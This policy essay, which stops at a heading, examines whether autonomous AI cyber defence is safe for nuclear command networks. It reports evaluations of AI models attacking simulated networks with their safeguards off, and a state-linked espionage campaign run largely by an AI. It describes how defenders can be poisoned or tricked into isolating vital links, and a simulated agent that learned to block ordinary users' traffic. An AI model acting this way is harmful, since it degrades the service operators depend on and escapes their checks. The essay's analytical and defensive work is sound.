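# Can autonomous cyber defence be trusted in nuclear-relevant systems?

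## Nuclear command networks and how automated cyber defence works in them

Nuclear-armed states run networks that carry warnings of attack to their leaders and orders back to their forces. As these states replace old equipment with digital equipment, they give intruders more software to attack. At least the United States has begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to help defend these networks. Some defensive software only raises an alarm, but some can block traffic, shut out a user or disconnect a machine before a person has read the alert. Specialists disagree about whether to allow this in networks that nuclear decisions depend on. A slow defence may let an attacker in, but a fast one may damage the network if it misreads the situation or an adversary tricks it.

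### What the networks do

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, equipment and systems that let a president make informed nuclear decisions and have forces carry them out (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). The American system has over 250 components: warning satellites and radars, command posts on the ground and in aircraft, and the phone lines, undersea cables, radios and satellite links between them. Separate military services added pieces over decades without an overall design, and people who work on it often call it a patchwork.

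The US Department of Defense, in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, lists five essential functions:

1. Detection, warning and attack characterisation. Sensors pick up a launch, and analysts work out what it is, where it came from and where it is going.
2. Adaptive nuclear planning. Staff prepare options for the president and change them as a crisis changes.
3. Decision-making conferencing. Secure lines connect the president with advisers and commanders.
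4. Receiving and executing presidential orders. Crews receive an order, check that it is genuine and carry it out.
5. Enabling the management and direction of forces. Commanders keep track of their forces and keep control of them, including after an attack.

(The Pentagon's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters divides the same work slightly differently, so other lists of five exist.) A cyber attack can disrupt these functions in different ways. False sensor data undermines the first, while a failed communications link disrupts the third and fourth even if all the data is correct.

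The always/never requirement applies to all five functions. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, divides it into positive control, which ensures that the weapons can always be used as ordered, and negative control, which ensures that nobody can use them without the president's explicit authorisation. Cortino and Murphy add accidents to the "never" half and note that the two halves are in tension. Extra locks and checks make unauthorised use harder, but they also create more points where an authorised order can be held up.

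Cyber defence faces the same tension. Disconnecting a suspect machine stops an intruder from sending forged messages through it, which serves "never", but it also stops genuine messages, which threatens "always". A president who gives a proper order because of a false warning has not broken the requirement, so the quality of the warning needs separate protection.

### Why more systems now count

Much of NC3 began as analogue equipment. A dedicated analogue circuit joins two points and runs little software, so an intruder has to reach the circuit itself. According to Hays, the shift to digital equipment makes systems faster, more resilient and better able to work together, but it also creates new weaknesses in cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Defenders now have to worry about the supply chain too, since a faulty or tampered-with component from a supplier is inside the network as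 soon as it is installed. Cortino and Murphy report that the Pentagon is moving NC3 communications on to internet-like networks and digital services, some of which may never have been tested under the conditions of a nuclear war.

The system's boundary has also become hard to draw. America's early-warning network detects both conventional and nuclear missile launches, and NC3 traffic passes over both commercial and government infrastructure. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of other networks, platforms and sensors feed into the nuclear enterprise or could connect to it. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, thinks the boundary is even less clear in some other nuclear-armed states.

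For that reason, the useful category is wider than NC3. A nuclear-relevant system is NC3 or any shared satellite, network, data source or supplier whose failure could impair NC3, or which another state could see as a nuclear target (known as entanglement). A company that runs a satellite link may be defending a nuclear-relevant system without knowing it, using the same automated tools as in the rest of its business.

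### The defensive cycle

In a fictional example, a radar site on a northern coast watches for missiles. Its reports go through a gateway, a computer that checks each message and relays it to a command centre further south. Queries and software updates travel the other way. Defensive software monitors the gateway and can isolate it, cutting its connections so that nothing passes in either direction. The backup line is slow, and staff have to switch it on by hand. One night the gateway starts sending data to an address it has never contacted.

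The cycle begins with collecting logs, alerts and records of traffic. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, note that the disk of one workstation may hold a terabyte, which is more than the software can take in, so designers have to summarise the network. The software cannot later use anything the summary leaves out. In simple research systems, the summary can be a single bit per machine, which records whether a monitoring tool has flagged an intrusion.

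The next step is detection, in which the software compares the new data with patterns of known attacks or with the gateway's normal behaviour, and the strange address sets off an alarm. An alarm only means that something is unusual. A person or program still has to judge whether the cause is an intruder, a fault, or a technician who connected a new maintenance server without telling anyone, and how far any intruder has got. The people in the command centre also need to know who sent the intruder.

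After making the judgement, the defender chooses a response action. It might block the one address, revoke an account, isolate the gateway or go on watching. Blocking the address keeps the radar reports flowing but leaves any intruder inside the machine. Isolating the gateway cuts off both the intruder and the radar reports. How much that loss matters depends on what the radar would have reported in the meantime. Hays puts the warning time at as little as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile attack, and at only minutes for a submarine-launched or hypersonic attack.

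Acting on a decision also takes time. Hicks and colleagues point out that scanning a machine, isolating it or restoring a service may take seconds, minutes or longer, and that these actions can overlap and sometimes fail. The defence may therefore be slow even if the decision takes only milliseconds. Recovery comes last and tends to take longest. Staff or software rebuild the gateway from a clean copy and check it, then must judge again whether an intruder is present before reconnecting it.

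### Four kinds of defending software

The oldest kind follows fixed rules that people wrote. For example, a rule might block any address the gateway contacts that is not on the approved list. Engineers can read such a rule and predict what it will do. It catches what its writers foresaw, but if a technician forgets to add a legitimate address to the list, the rule will block that address every time.

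A trained detector is a statistical model that engineers fit to past data, such as a year of the gateway's traffic. It scores how suspicious the present traffic looks. The detector takes no action itself, but people often connect it to a fixed rule, such as "isolate above 0.9". Together they form an automatic defence that is harder to predict than the rule suggests.

Reinforcement-learning agents learn which action to take by trial and error, and much of the research on autonomous cyber defence concerns them. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action such as scan, deny or restore, and gets a numerical reward. Training searches for the policy, a mapping from observations to actions, that earns the highest expected sum of future rewards:

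$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. Hicks and colleagues give typical rewards of −2 when an attacker has compromised a machine, −1 for restoring one, and +0.1 for taking no action.

Those values determine how likely an intrusion must be before an agent should restore the gateway. Let p be the probability that an intruder controls the gateway, suppose that restoring it always works and takes one step, and set γ to 1. Over a single step, waiting earns 0.1 − 2p on average and restoring earns −1, so restoring is better once p exceeds 0.55. If an intruder left alone would stay for five steps, the threshold falls to about 0.11. The threshold is the same on an ordinary day and during a missile alert, unless the designers build the difference into the observations and the rewards. Hicks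 and colleagues warn of a milder version of this mistake, in which a reward function treats restoring an office user's machine and restoring an operational server as equivalent.

Researchers also train these agents in simulators so that their mistakes don't disrupt a working network, but an agent that does well in a simulator may behave unpredictably outside it. According to the same paper, if the simulator contains no realistic ordinary users, the agent may learn to keep attackers out by disrupting normal traffic, a risk that is directly relevant to the gateway.

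The newest agents are built on language models that a company has already trained on vast amounts of text. They read logs, write out a plan and run tools, and they can apply what people have written about computers and attacks to an unfamiliar network. Hicks and colleagues see a weakness in that, because attackers often exploit the assumptions people made when they designed a system, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent need not inherit those assumptions. Shanahan expects that, for advanced AI agents in general, it will be far harder to enforce what they must not do than to direct them towards a task.

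### How much the software may do alone

The kind of software does not settle how much power it has. A crude fixed rule can act with nobody watching, and a sophisticated agent can be limited to writing memos. Four levels of delegation cover most arrangements:

| Level | What the software does at the gateway | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Reports the alarm and recommends isolation | Decides, and isolates the gateway by hand |
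| Approval | Prepares the isolation and waits | Says yes or no (human in the loop) |
| Veto | Isolates the gateway unless someone objects | Watches, and can stop or reverse it (human on the loop) |
| Full autonomy | Isolates the gateway | Learns of it afterwards |

Veto and full autonomy both count as autonomous cyber defence because no person approves the response before it happens. An organisation can also set the level separately for each action, so that the same program can block an address on its own but needs approval to isolate the gateway. Saying only that a network has "autonomous defence" or "a human in the loop" therefore leaves out the most important detail, which is what actions the description applies to.

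### What is publicly known about deployment

The most direct public evidence of work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity is a single remark by Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts of military AI, in a June 2026 interview with the defence website War on the Rocks. They said that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, but that progress had not stopped, citing its incorporation in NC3 cybersecurity as an example. They did not say in the interview which networks they meant, what kind of AI, or whether it responds to attacks or only looks for them, so the remark supports little more than the claim that work is under way.

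Earlier statements are loosely consistent with this. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) reports remarks by Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command at a conference in March 2025. Neuman said that AI should pick the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces, since a human operator could not tell which of many paths an adversary had compromised. This is effectively a response action, because software that steers messages away from a suspect gateway partly isolates it. Neuman also insisted on a human in the loop, because corrupted data would corrupt the output. Another officer briefly mentioned using AI to spot trends in cybersecurity.

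In September 2025 Shanahan saw "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly in its NC3 systems. This is hard to reconcile with what Scharre and Depp said nine months later. The situation may have changed in between, or Shanahan may have been referring to warning and decision-making but not network security. In January 2026 Hays made the narrower claim that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to use AI in the critical decision nodes of NC3. He also described research by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on autonomous agents to defend mission-critical networks, and suggested that such tools could detect disruptions to nuclear communications, reroute traffic and recover faster than people.

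Hays sorts possible uses of AI in NC3 by risk, using his own judgement rather than measurement. He rates monitoring system health and flagging anomalies as low risk. He rates rerouting that bypasses a key decision-maker or accidentally cuts off a command node as medium risk, and automatically isolating the gateway would presumably belong in that category.

Two news reports suggest wider interest, though neither shows an autonomous defender at work in NC3. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies* reports that US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, is setting up an alliance with firms and universities to develop NC3 technology. ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks* reports that in August 2026 the commander of the Air Force's cyber arm called for defences that move as fast as AI-driven attacks,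 though he was speaking of Air Force networks generally.

There is less evidence from outside the United States. Britain has the best-documented programme, Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, under the Ministry of Defence's laboratory Dstl. Hicks and colleagues describe four training environments that came out of it, from an abstract simulator called Yawning Titan to PalisAIDE, which uses virtual machines and real hardware. One aim was to train an agent in simulation and move it to a real system, which the programme did with some success after a good deal of engineering. Britain has therefore built and tried such agents, but nothing in that account connects them to British nuclear forces. For Russia, China, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, there seems to be no comparable public statement about AI in the cyber defence of nuclear networks. China's agreement with the United States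 in November 2024 on human control covers the use of nuclear weapons but does not address who or what may disconnect a network gateway.

Governments keep the rest secret because describing the defence would help an attacker. Outsiders do not know which NC3 networks use AI in their defences, what response actions it may take without approval, how it performed in tests, or whether it has ever cut off something it should have left alone.

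## The case for letting machines respond first

People who favour autonomous response argue that an attack run by software can reach something vital before a person has decided how to respond. If so, a defence that waits for approval will lose, however good that person's judgement is. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) argues that autonomous agents could remove the limits set by how fast people respond and how much information they can process. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) describes full autonomy, with less human intervention and faster responses, as the stated goal of defence-funded research in the field.

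These researchers are writing about networks in general. For NC3, the argument rests on the "always" half of the always/never requirement, because an intruder who disables the network can stop a legitimate order from arriving. The short warning time strengthens the argument. If leaders have 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an intercontinental attack, an operator who spends five minutes deciding whether to isolate a gateway uses a sixth to a third of that time.

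### The speed inequality

The argument comes down to an inequality:

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{attack}}$$

The left side is the time the defender takes to notice the intrusion, choose a response and carry it out. The right side is the time the attacker takes to reach something vital. Both times start when the attacker gets into the network.

In the gateway example, suppose that the monitoring software detects the strange traffic after 20 seconds and that cutting the connections takes 10. The night operator needs five minutes to read the alert, ring a technician to rule out maintenance work, and approve the isolation. An automated decision would take half a second. The defence takes 5 minutes 30 seconds with the operator and 30.5 seconds without. If the intruder needs three minutes to get from the gateway into the command centre, the operator finishes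 two and a half minutes too late, while the software finishes about two and a half minutes early.

Automating the decision changes the outcome only if the attacker needs between 30.5 seconds and 5 minutes 30 seconds. Both defences would stop an intruder who needs an hour and fail against one who needs ten seconds. Slower detection shifts this window later but doesn't widen it. If the intrusion goes unnoticed for six hours, the software still saves only five minutes, which will rarely matter by then.

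The operator could easily take longer than five minutes to answer, particularly if many alarms arrive at once. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists the attacker's choice of timing among the advantages of offence. An attacker can pick a night shift or the middle of a missile alert, when a person is likely to take longest to answer.

### How fast attacks move

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published some of the best evidence on what AI attackers can do. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts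 and completing 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a test built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The models began with access to the network, met no active defenders or defensive tools, and were not penalised for setting off alarms. The 20 hours also measures how much work the attack would be for people, not how long the model took. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, but this shows that models are becoming more capable, not necessarily faster.

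A harder test in December 2026 did produce running times. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated research company with protective software on three separately administered groups of Windows machines, and did not plant a route for an attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

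The network had automated protection, but no security team or AI responders. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows's protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

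On these figures the operator's five-minute delay looks small, at about half a percent of 15.4 hours. If the alarm sounds early in an attack like this, a person has plenty of time to act. Advocates of autonomy can answer that the models spent some of those hours working out the attack, and that a state can do that slow part months before a crisis. Lohn examines the proposition, from work by Healey, Jervis and Nandrajog, that cyber conflict moves at network speed in its tactics but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. The inequality depends on how long the attacker needs once inside the gateway, which can't be determined from the running time of a whole attack on a company network.

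Attackers have already used AI in this way outside the laboratory. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations. *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026) lists technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies among the targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself, so the attackers had largely taken humans out of the loop. The case is weak evidence about the pace of sabotage, however, because this was espionage, and spies who want to stay hidden have reason to move slowly.

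The security company Palo Alto Networks advises building defences that can respond in minutes, because AI-powered attacks may soon unfold that quickly, CyberScoop reports. This is a forecast from a company that sells such defences. If it's right, attacks will move at speeds at which the operator's five minutes decide the outcome.

More attackers are also likely to have these tools. In July 2026 AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were closer behind the leading models on cyber tasks than in 2025, when it measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. AISI did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent gains made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

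### What autonomous defenders can do

A fast defender is only useful if it usually picks the right response. Many reinforcement-learning agents have the more basic problem that they fit only the network they trained on. The size of the agent's neural network depends on the number of machines it watches, so when engineers add a workstation they have to retrain the agent. Dudman and Bull designed a set of extensions called TERLA to remove that limit, and it works in three steps:

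1. The software turns what it observes into a graph of machines and their connections, and a neural network compresses the graph into a summary of 70 numbers, however large the network is.
2. The agent picks one of five actions by description, such as "re-image the most compromised host", which means wiping the machine and reinstalling it from a clean copy.
3. A separate program finds a machine that fits the description, using only alerts that a real network would provide.

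They tested it in CAGE Challenge 4, a simulator from a public competition backed by Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The simulated network has five defended segments, ordinary users, a mission with changing priorities, and a detector that raises false alarms and misses some attacks. Each kind of defender played 100 runs of 500 steps and lost points when attackers took over machines or users lost services.

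| Defender | Mean score | Penalty avoided, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| No defensive action | −6,650 | 0% |
| Random actions | −5,150 | 23% |
| Standard learning agents | −2,825 | 58% |
| TERLA, a separate agent for each segment | −2,773 | 58% |
| TERLA, one agent copied to every segment | −2,048 | 69% |

The 69 percent is the share of the penalty that the agent avoided, not the share of attacks it stopped. The TERLA agents acted in only 6 to 7 percent of steps, against about a third for the standard agents, but their most common action was restoring a machine, which takes it out of service for a while. Dudman and Bull also left out the simulator's option to block traffic between zones, its closest equivalent to isolating the gateway. The result therefore shows that one agent can defend networks of different shapes, but it does not test the decision to isolate the gateway.

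*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) shows how much such results depend on the attacker. The experiment used two strong defenders for CAGE Challenge 2, an earlier simulator with 13 machines. CardiffUni had won that competition, and KEEP is a newer agent from 2026. Both kept the competition's two scripted attackers from ever disrupting the critical server.

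The researchers then trained new attackers against each defender, rewarding them for each stage of progress towards the server. Some of these attackers could also flood machines with traffic, or break in with a 10 percent chance of detection, down from 95 percent. The best attacker disrupted the server in 73 percent of time steps. CardiffUni lost badly even to a trained attacker with no new abilities, which succeeded in 66 percent of steps. KEEP withstood that attacker but failed once the attackers gained new abilities.

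Retraining KEEP against the new attackers cut their success rate to zero in three of the four scenarios and to 8 percent in the other, and KEEP did only slightly worse against the old scripted attackers. This is encouraging for networks that face frequent attacks, because defenders can collect examples and retrain. It is less encouraging for NC3, because a state might save its best technique for a crisis, leaving the defender no examples of it to train on. The new attackers in the test were also the same ones KEEP had trained against, and the researchers did not report training another attacker to beat the retrained agent.

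Better scoring and simpler goals may produce safer agents. Bates and colleagues noticed that standard scores can miss a break-in if the defender cleans the machine before the time step ends. In their example, an attacker holds three machines during the step but only two at the end, so the usual score counts two where theirs counts three. The difference would matter at the gateway, because an intruder who holds it briefly may still have time to send a forged message.

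When Bates and colleagues compared reward functions using the stricter count, the best agents in their abstract test networks had learned from a very simple one, which gave plus one when the attacker held no machines and minus one when the attacker held them all. On average, these agents lost fewer machines than agents trained on detailed lists of penalties. Agents trained on simple rewards could also learn to use actions with drawbacks sparingly, even when the rewards did not penalise those actions. However, the simple reward has to match the real goal, and the agent has to encounter it often enough to learn from it.

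### From the simulator to the network

All of these scores come from simulators. Hicks and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 25 specialists, divide the gap between simulators and real networks into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between simulated machines, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap, which would remain even with a perfect copy of the network, arises when designers turn the network's activity into the observations, actions, rewards and separate time steps that a learning agent needs.

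Simple simulators train agents with little computing power, but an agent can learn to exploit quirks that exist only in the simulator. Small network changes, such as reordering the machines or altering a few connections, can also badly weaken trained defenders, as Wolk and others found in 2022 work cited by Potteiger and colleagues. TERLA addresses that weakness, and the British programme has had some success in getting agents trained in simulation to work outside it. But Dudman and Bull do not propose putting their agent in charge of a live network. One next step they suggest is using it as an adviser on an emulated network, with a real intrusion detector and people who receive its recommendations.

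Simulators of this kind are also a poor test of the speed argument. In CAGE Challenge 4, a response may take up to five steps to carry out, but choosing it takes no time. Neither Dudman and Bull nor Potteiger and colleagues compare their agents with a human team that decides more slowly. Bates and colleagues come a little closer by including runs in which the attacker sometimes moves twice before the defender can reply. The simulations provide evidence about whether agents choose well. There is little dispute that machines decide faster than people, but how many attacks the extra speed would stop is still unmeasured.

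The gap between simulation and the real network is probably wider for NC3 than for an office network. Engineers can record an ordinary week of traffic at the gateway and rebuild it in a simulator, but they have no recording of traffic during a nuclear attack, when sensors, commanders and damaged links would all behave unusually. That is also when wrongly isolating part of the network would do the most harm.

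### A safer job than warning or targeting

Supporters can also argue that if AI enters NC3 at all, network defence is one of the safer uses for it. An AI that misreads radar data could falsely warn a president of incoming missiles, and one that picks targets could shape the strike order. An AI that defends the network does neither job. Its mistakes affect connections, which staff can usually restore, and people still stand between it and any weapon.

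Another reason is practical: cyber defence has more real data for training. Lohn points out that normal operations, experiments and contests between programs all produce useful training data. Developers of a network defender can also learn from plenty of real intrusions, at least on other networks, whereas there are no real nuclear attacks from which to train a warning system.

Guarding the network is a safer job for AI than judging whether an attack is under way, but only if the software can't remove the evidence people use to make that judgement. The two jobs overlap, because isolating the gateway hides the radar reports from the warning staff. The claim is stronger for monitoring, which Hays rated as low risk, than for autonomous isolation.

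### The patching objection

Fast response does not fix the flaw that let the attacker in. Krishnan argues that attackers now work at the speed of a prompt, while defenders wait for procurement, testing, vendor certification and regulatory approval. The cybersecurity investor Lucas Nelson, quoted in Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, likewise says that "remediation still moves at human speed." In April 2026, fewer than one percent of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found had been fixed. That count dates from within days of the model's announcement, so it partly reflects how recently the owners had learned of the flaws.

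AI can speed up part of this work. *When AI leaves the lab*, an account of trials in British government cyber defence, reports that the strongest results came from giving models narrow tasks inside a structured process, with a human expert involved in anything that mattered. AISI also used several models to look for flaws in a test copy of its own platform, and each found something worth patching. These results are useful and come from real systems, but they mostly concern finding flaws, which is often quicker than fixing them safely.

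Krishnan gives two reasons why software can't simply install every fix. A flaw may be in a library that dozens of programs share, so several teams have to coordinate the repair and check that nothing else breaks. Some equipment, such as the control system of a running nuclear plant, can't stop for an update. Goldstein reports a related warning from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks that operators leave critical infrastructure without updates for years because its parts must keep working together and one failure may set off others. NC3, with its hundreds of components from different decades, probably has both problems.

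Advocates of autonomous response can reply that slow patching makes fast containment more valuable. If a known flaw will stay open for a month, defenders need a way to stop people exploiting it until then. This is consistent with the NCSC's advice to organisations, which is to address vulnerabilities within hours, but also to respond rapidly and be able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running.

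However, repeated containment interrupts service. Suppose the gateway's flaw takes 30 days to patch, and an attacker exploits it once a day. Each time, the software isolates the gateway, and staff rebuild it from a clean copy that contains the same flaw. Even if each rebuild took only 20 minutes, the gateway would be out of service for ten hours over the month, and the attacker could choose when.

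Krishnan recommends redundancy and manual fallbacks for systems that nobody can patch in time. The radar site's fallback is a backup line that staff must switch on by hand. The software can cut off the intruder in about 30 seconds, but the command centre will receive nothing from the radar until someone switches on that line.

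## The case against giving machines the response

Opponents of autonomous response have a different attack on the gateway in mind. The attacker has not broken in and doesn't need to. Making the traffic look as if someone has broken in is enough, because the software will then cut off the radar reports by itself. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. The defender acts on evidence that an attacker can partly shape.
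2. An attacker who learns what triggers a response can cause it on purpose.
3. At machine speed, no person catches the mistake before the response takes effect.
4. In a nuclear-relevant system, the wrongly triggered response may itself break a vital link or look hostile to another state.
5. Nobody can test the system under the conditions that matter.

The conclusion of this argument is that nuclear-armed states should not let software respond in these systems without a person's approval. No single writer seems to have made the whole argument. Its premises come from several people, most of whom wrote about missile warning or weapons rather than network defence, so each premise is worth checking against the gateway.

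### Evidence an attacker can shape

Anyone who can send traffic to the gateway can add to the records its defensive software uses. Johnson and Krabill (2020) note in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* that using machine learning to protect a network may also give an attacker more points at which to manipulate it.

In a chapter of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019), a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae explain that autonomy makes it harder to reduce a computer's attack surface, which means all the points where an attacker can interact with it. Engineers often reduce it by removing functions, restricting inputs or keeping the machine off every network, but software that handles complex situations by itself needs many inputs and a wide range of functions. At the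 gateway, an attacker facing a fixed rule that checks only the destination address has one thing to fake. A detector that weighs dozens of features of the traffic may catch more real intrusions, but nobody can list every combination that would set it off.

An attacker can also exploit a trained model by crafting an input, known as an adversarial example, that reliably makes it give a wrong answer. Avin and Amadae wrote in 2019 that researchers had found no robust solution. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, Tamburrini (2023) still saw no patch, and cited an experiment in which a cheap projector made an AI system read a stop sign as a speed limit. An attacker can also poison a model by corrupting its training data. If an intruder was already in the gateway during the year of traffic used to train the detector, the detector may treat the intruder's traffic as normal.

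That intruder is using false evidence to hide. The case against autonomous response depends more on the reverse, faking an attack, which is probably easier because the fake traffic only has to look like an attack. Hardly anyone would deny that attackers can shape some of the evidence, but people disagree about how much, since an attacker who can forge traffic may still be unable to forge the technician's answer on the phone.

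### Triggering the response on purpose

An adversary who can cause a false alarm can choose when it happens, whereas ordinary false positives, which are alarms raised by harmless activity, come at random times. Suppose the software wrongly isolates the gateway once a year, at random, for 20 minutes. The chance that this overlaps a particular 30-minute missile warning is about 1 in 10,500 (a 50-minute window in a year of 525,600 minutes). If an adversary planning a strike knows a trick that triggers the isolation half the time, the chance rises to 1 in 2, but tests of the ordinary false-positive rate would give the same result in both cases.

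To exploit an automated response, an adversary first has to learn what triggers it. Avin and Amadae describe how a state might prepare an attack on a rival's nuclear networks. The state searches procurement and contractor records to find out which products the rival has installed, gets a copy or builds a replica, and has a program try huge numbers of inputs to see what breaks. They were describing a search for software flaws, but the same method could show what makes an autonomous defender isolate a machine. Secrecy makes this harder for custom-built NC3 software. It offers less protection to a satellite company that guards a shared link with a commercial product, because the adversary can buy the same product.

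### MonsterMind

The clearest example from cyber defence is a programme called MonsterMind. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described it to *Wired* in 2014. The Moscow Times (2014) reports that he learned of it during a briefing about the agency's data-storage site in Utah.

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, the NSA planned software that would constantly monitor traffic for patterns indicating known or suspected foreign attacks. It could counterattack without human involvement. This is hack-back, a response that disrupts the supposed attacker by acting outside the defender's network.

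Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through other countries. Someone in China could make an attack look Russian, he said, and the United States would end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital." The trick would work like this:

1. The attacker in China takes over a computer in a Russian hospital.
2. From there, the attacker launches an attack on an American network, choosing a well-known method so that the software will recognise it.
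3. The software matches the pattern and traces the traffic to the hospital.
4. The software disables the hospital's computer, and Russia sees an American attack on a hospital.

The traffic really did come from the hospital, so the attacker did not have to forge its origin. The mistake was to infer that the computer's owner was responsible. Simply blocking the traffic would have been the right response whoever had sent it. Hack-back requires the defender to know who is responsible, which Johnson and Krabill consider virtually impossible to establish at machine speed. Even slow tracing has limits. The Christian Science Monitor cites a 2010 finding by a US House subcommittee that tracing interactions may help locate an attack's origin afterwards, but that tracing every interaction is impractical and probably unconstitutional. Snowden also objected on privacy grounds that the NSA would need access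 to virtually all private communications entering the United States from abroad.

The public knows about MonsterMind only through Snowden's account, which news outlets reported differently. The Christian Science Monitor described the programme as "in the works", whereas PBS News Hour said that the government "ran" it. SecurityWeek attributed the story to a leaked document and said that *Wired* had reviewed some of the leaked files, but no document describing the programme seems to have become public. The NSA declined to discuss specifics. Outsiders therefore don't know whether anyone finished building it or what firing back would have involved, and nothing in these reports links it to NC3. Snowden, an insider, thought this failure likely enough to warn about, but the reports don't show that it ever happened.

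### Nobody in time to catch the mistake

Johnson and Krabill see a significant risk in the time between an autonomous system failing and a person correcting it, and they add that this time shrinks when someone has caused the failure deliberately. At the gateway, the software would act on the fake traffic after 30.5 seconds, but the operator's check would still take five minutes. Even if the operator makes no mistakes and reconnects the gateway immediately after the check, the command centre would lose about five minutes of radar reports.

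Making the software wait for the operator, the obvious remedy, gives up the speed that was the reason for automating. Tamburrini describes the same dilemma in missile warning. Mistakes there could do so much harm that people must verify what an AI system reports, and checking may take up the time the system saved. Verification is also difficult, because a trained model may rely on features of the data that mean nothing to a person.

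John Borrie, in another chapter of the SIPRI volume, compares nuclear command to a dumb-bell. One weight is detecting an attack, the other is responding to it, and the bar between them is human assessment and decision. He cites warnings from Charles Perrow, Scott Sagan and Paul Bracken that hidden interactions in nuclear command systems can have catastrophic results, and concludes that the weights should not touch. In network defence, connecting a detector to an automatic isolation rule lets detection trigger a response without a human decision. However, Borrie was writing about nuclear launch, and wrongly isolating a gateway is much less final than launching a missile. His warning therefore supports caution in network defence, but not necessarily the same prohibition.

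The past behaviour of states also provides some evidence against automating the response. According to an article in Just Security on autonomous attack agents, decades of cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because human operators controlled them and calibrated them carefully. That record concerns attacks, so it counts heavily against automatic hack-back but has little bearing on software that blocks traffic within a defender's own network.

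### When the response does the damage

If the software isolates the gateway during a missile alert, the command centre may not be able to tell at first whether its own defences have disconnected the radar or an enemy has destroyed it. The defence log would show which had happened, but someone would first have to read it and tell the people interpreting the loss of radar data.

Other states may misread a response too. Avin and Amadae warn that an attacker may consider a satellite or intelligence system conventional, while the victim, who also uses it for nuclear forces, sees an attack on those forces. Automatic hack-back could hit such a system by mistake, since the software cannot reliably determine what else depends on the foreign server it strikes. Johnson and Krabill cite research suggesting that Chinese analysts regard any intrusion into China's NC3 as highly escalatory, even if the intruder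 only wants to spy. Russian analysts tend to think their own system is better insulated. Whether such a misreading could lead to nuclear use is a separate question.

The damage from a wrong response depends heavily on the network's design. If a second line carried the radar reports automatically whenever the gateway went down, tricking the software would achieve little. Avin and Amadae therefore put redundancy first among their protections for NC3. The premise is strongest for links that, like the one in the example, have a slow manual backup.

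### Conditions nobody can reproduce

In the SIPRI volume he edited, Vincent Boulanin argues that nuclear command and control is too safety-critical to leave to algorithms that engineers and operators can't fully understand. He adds that states would have to solve difficult testing and verification problems before they could trust machine learning in nuclear-related missions. Tamburrini warns that a missile-warning system could still make a disastrous error even if its measured accuracy were good.

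For a network defender, the missing data are examples of a skilled adversary trying to trick it during a nuclear crisis. A standard calculation shows how many a tester would need. If the software wrongly isolates the gateway in a fraction p of crises, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

$$(1-p)^n$$

To be 95 percent confident that the chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000 per trial, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. They could simulate that many, but the result would hold only for tricks like those they had thought of, and an adversary would look for others.

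### Human defenders can be deceived too

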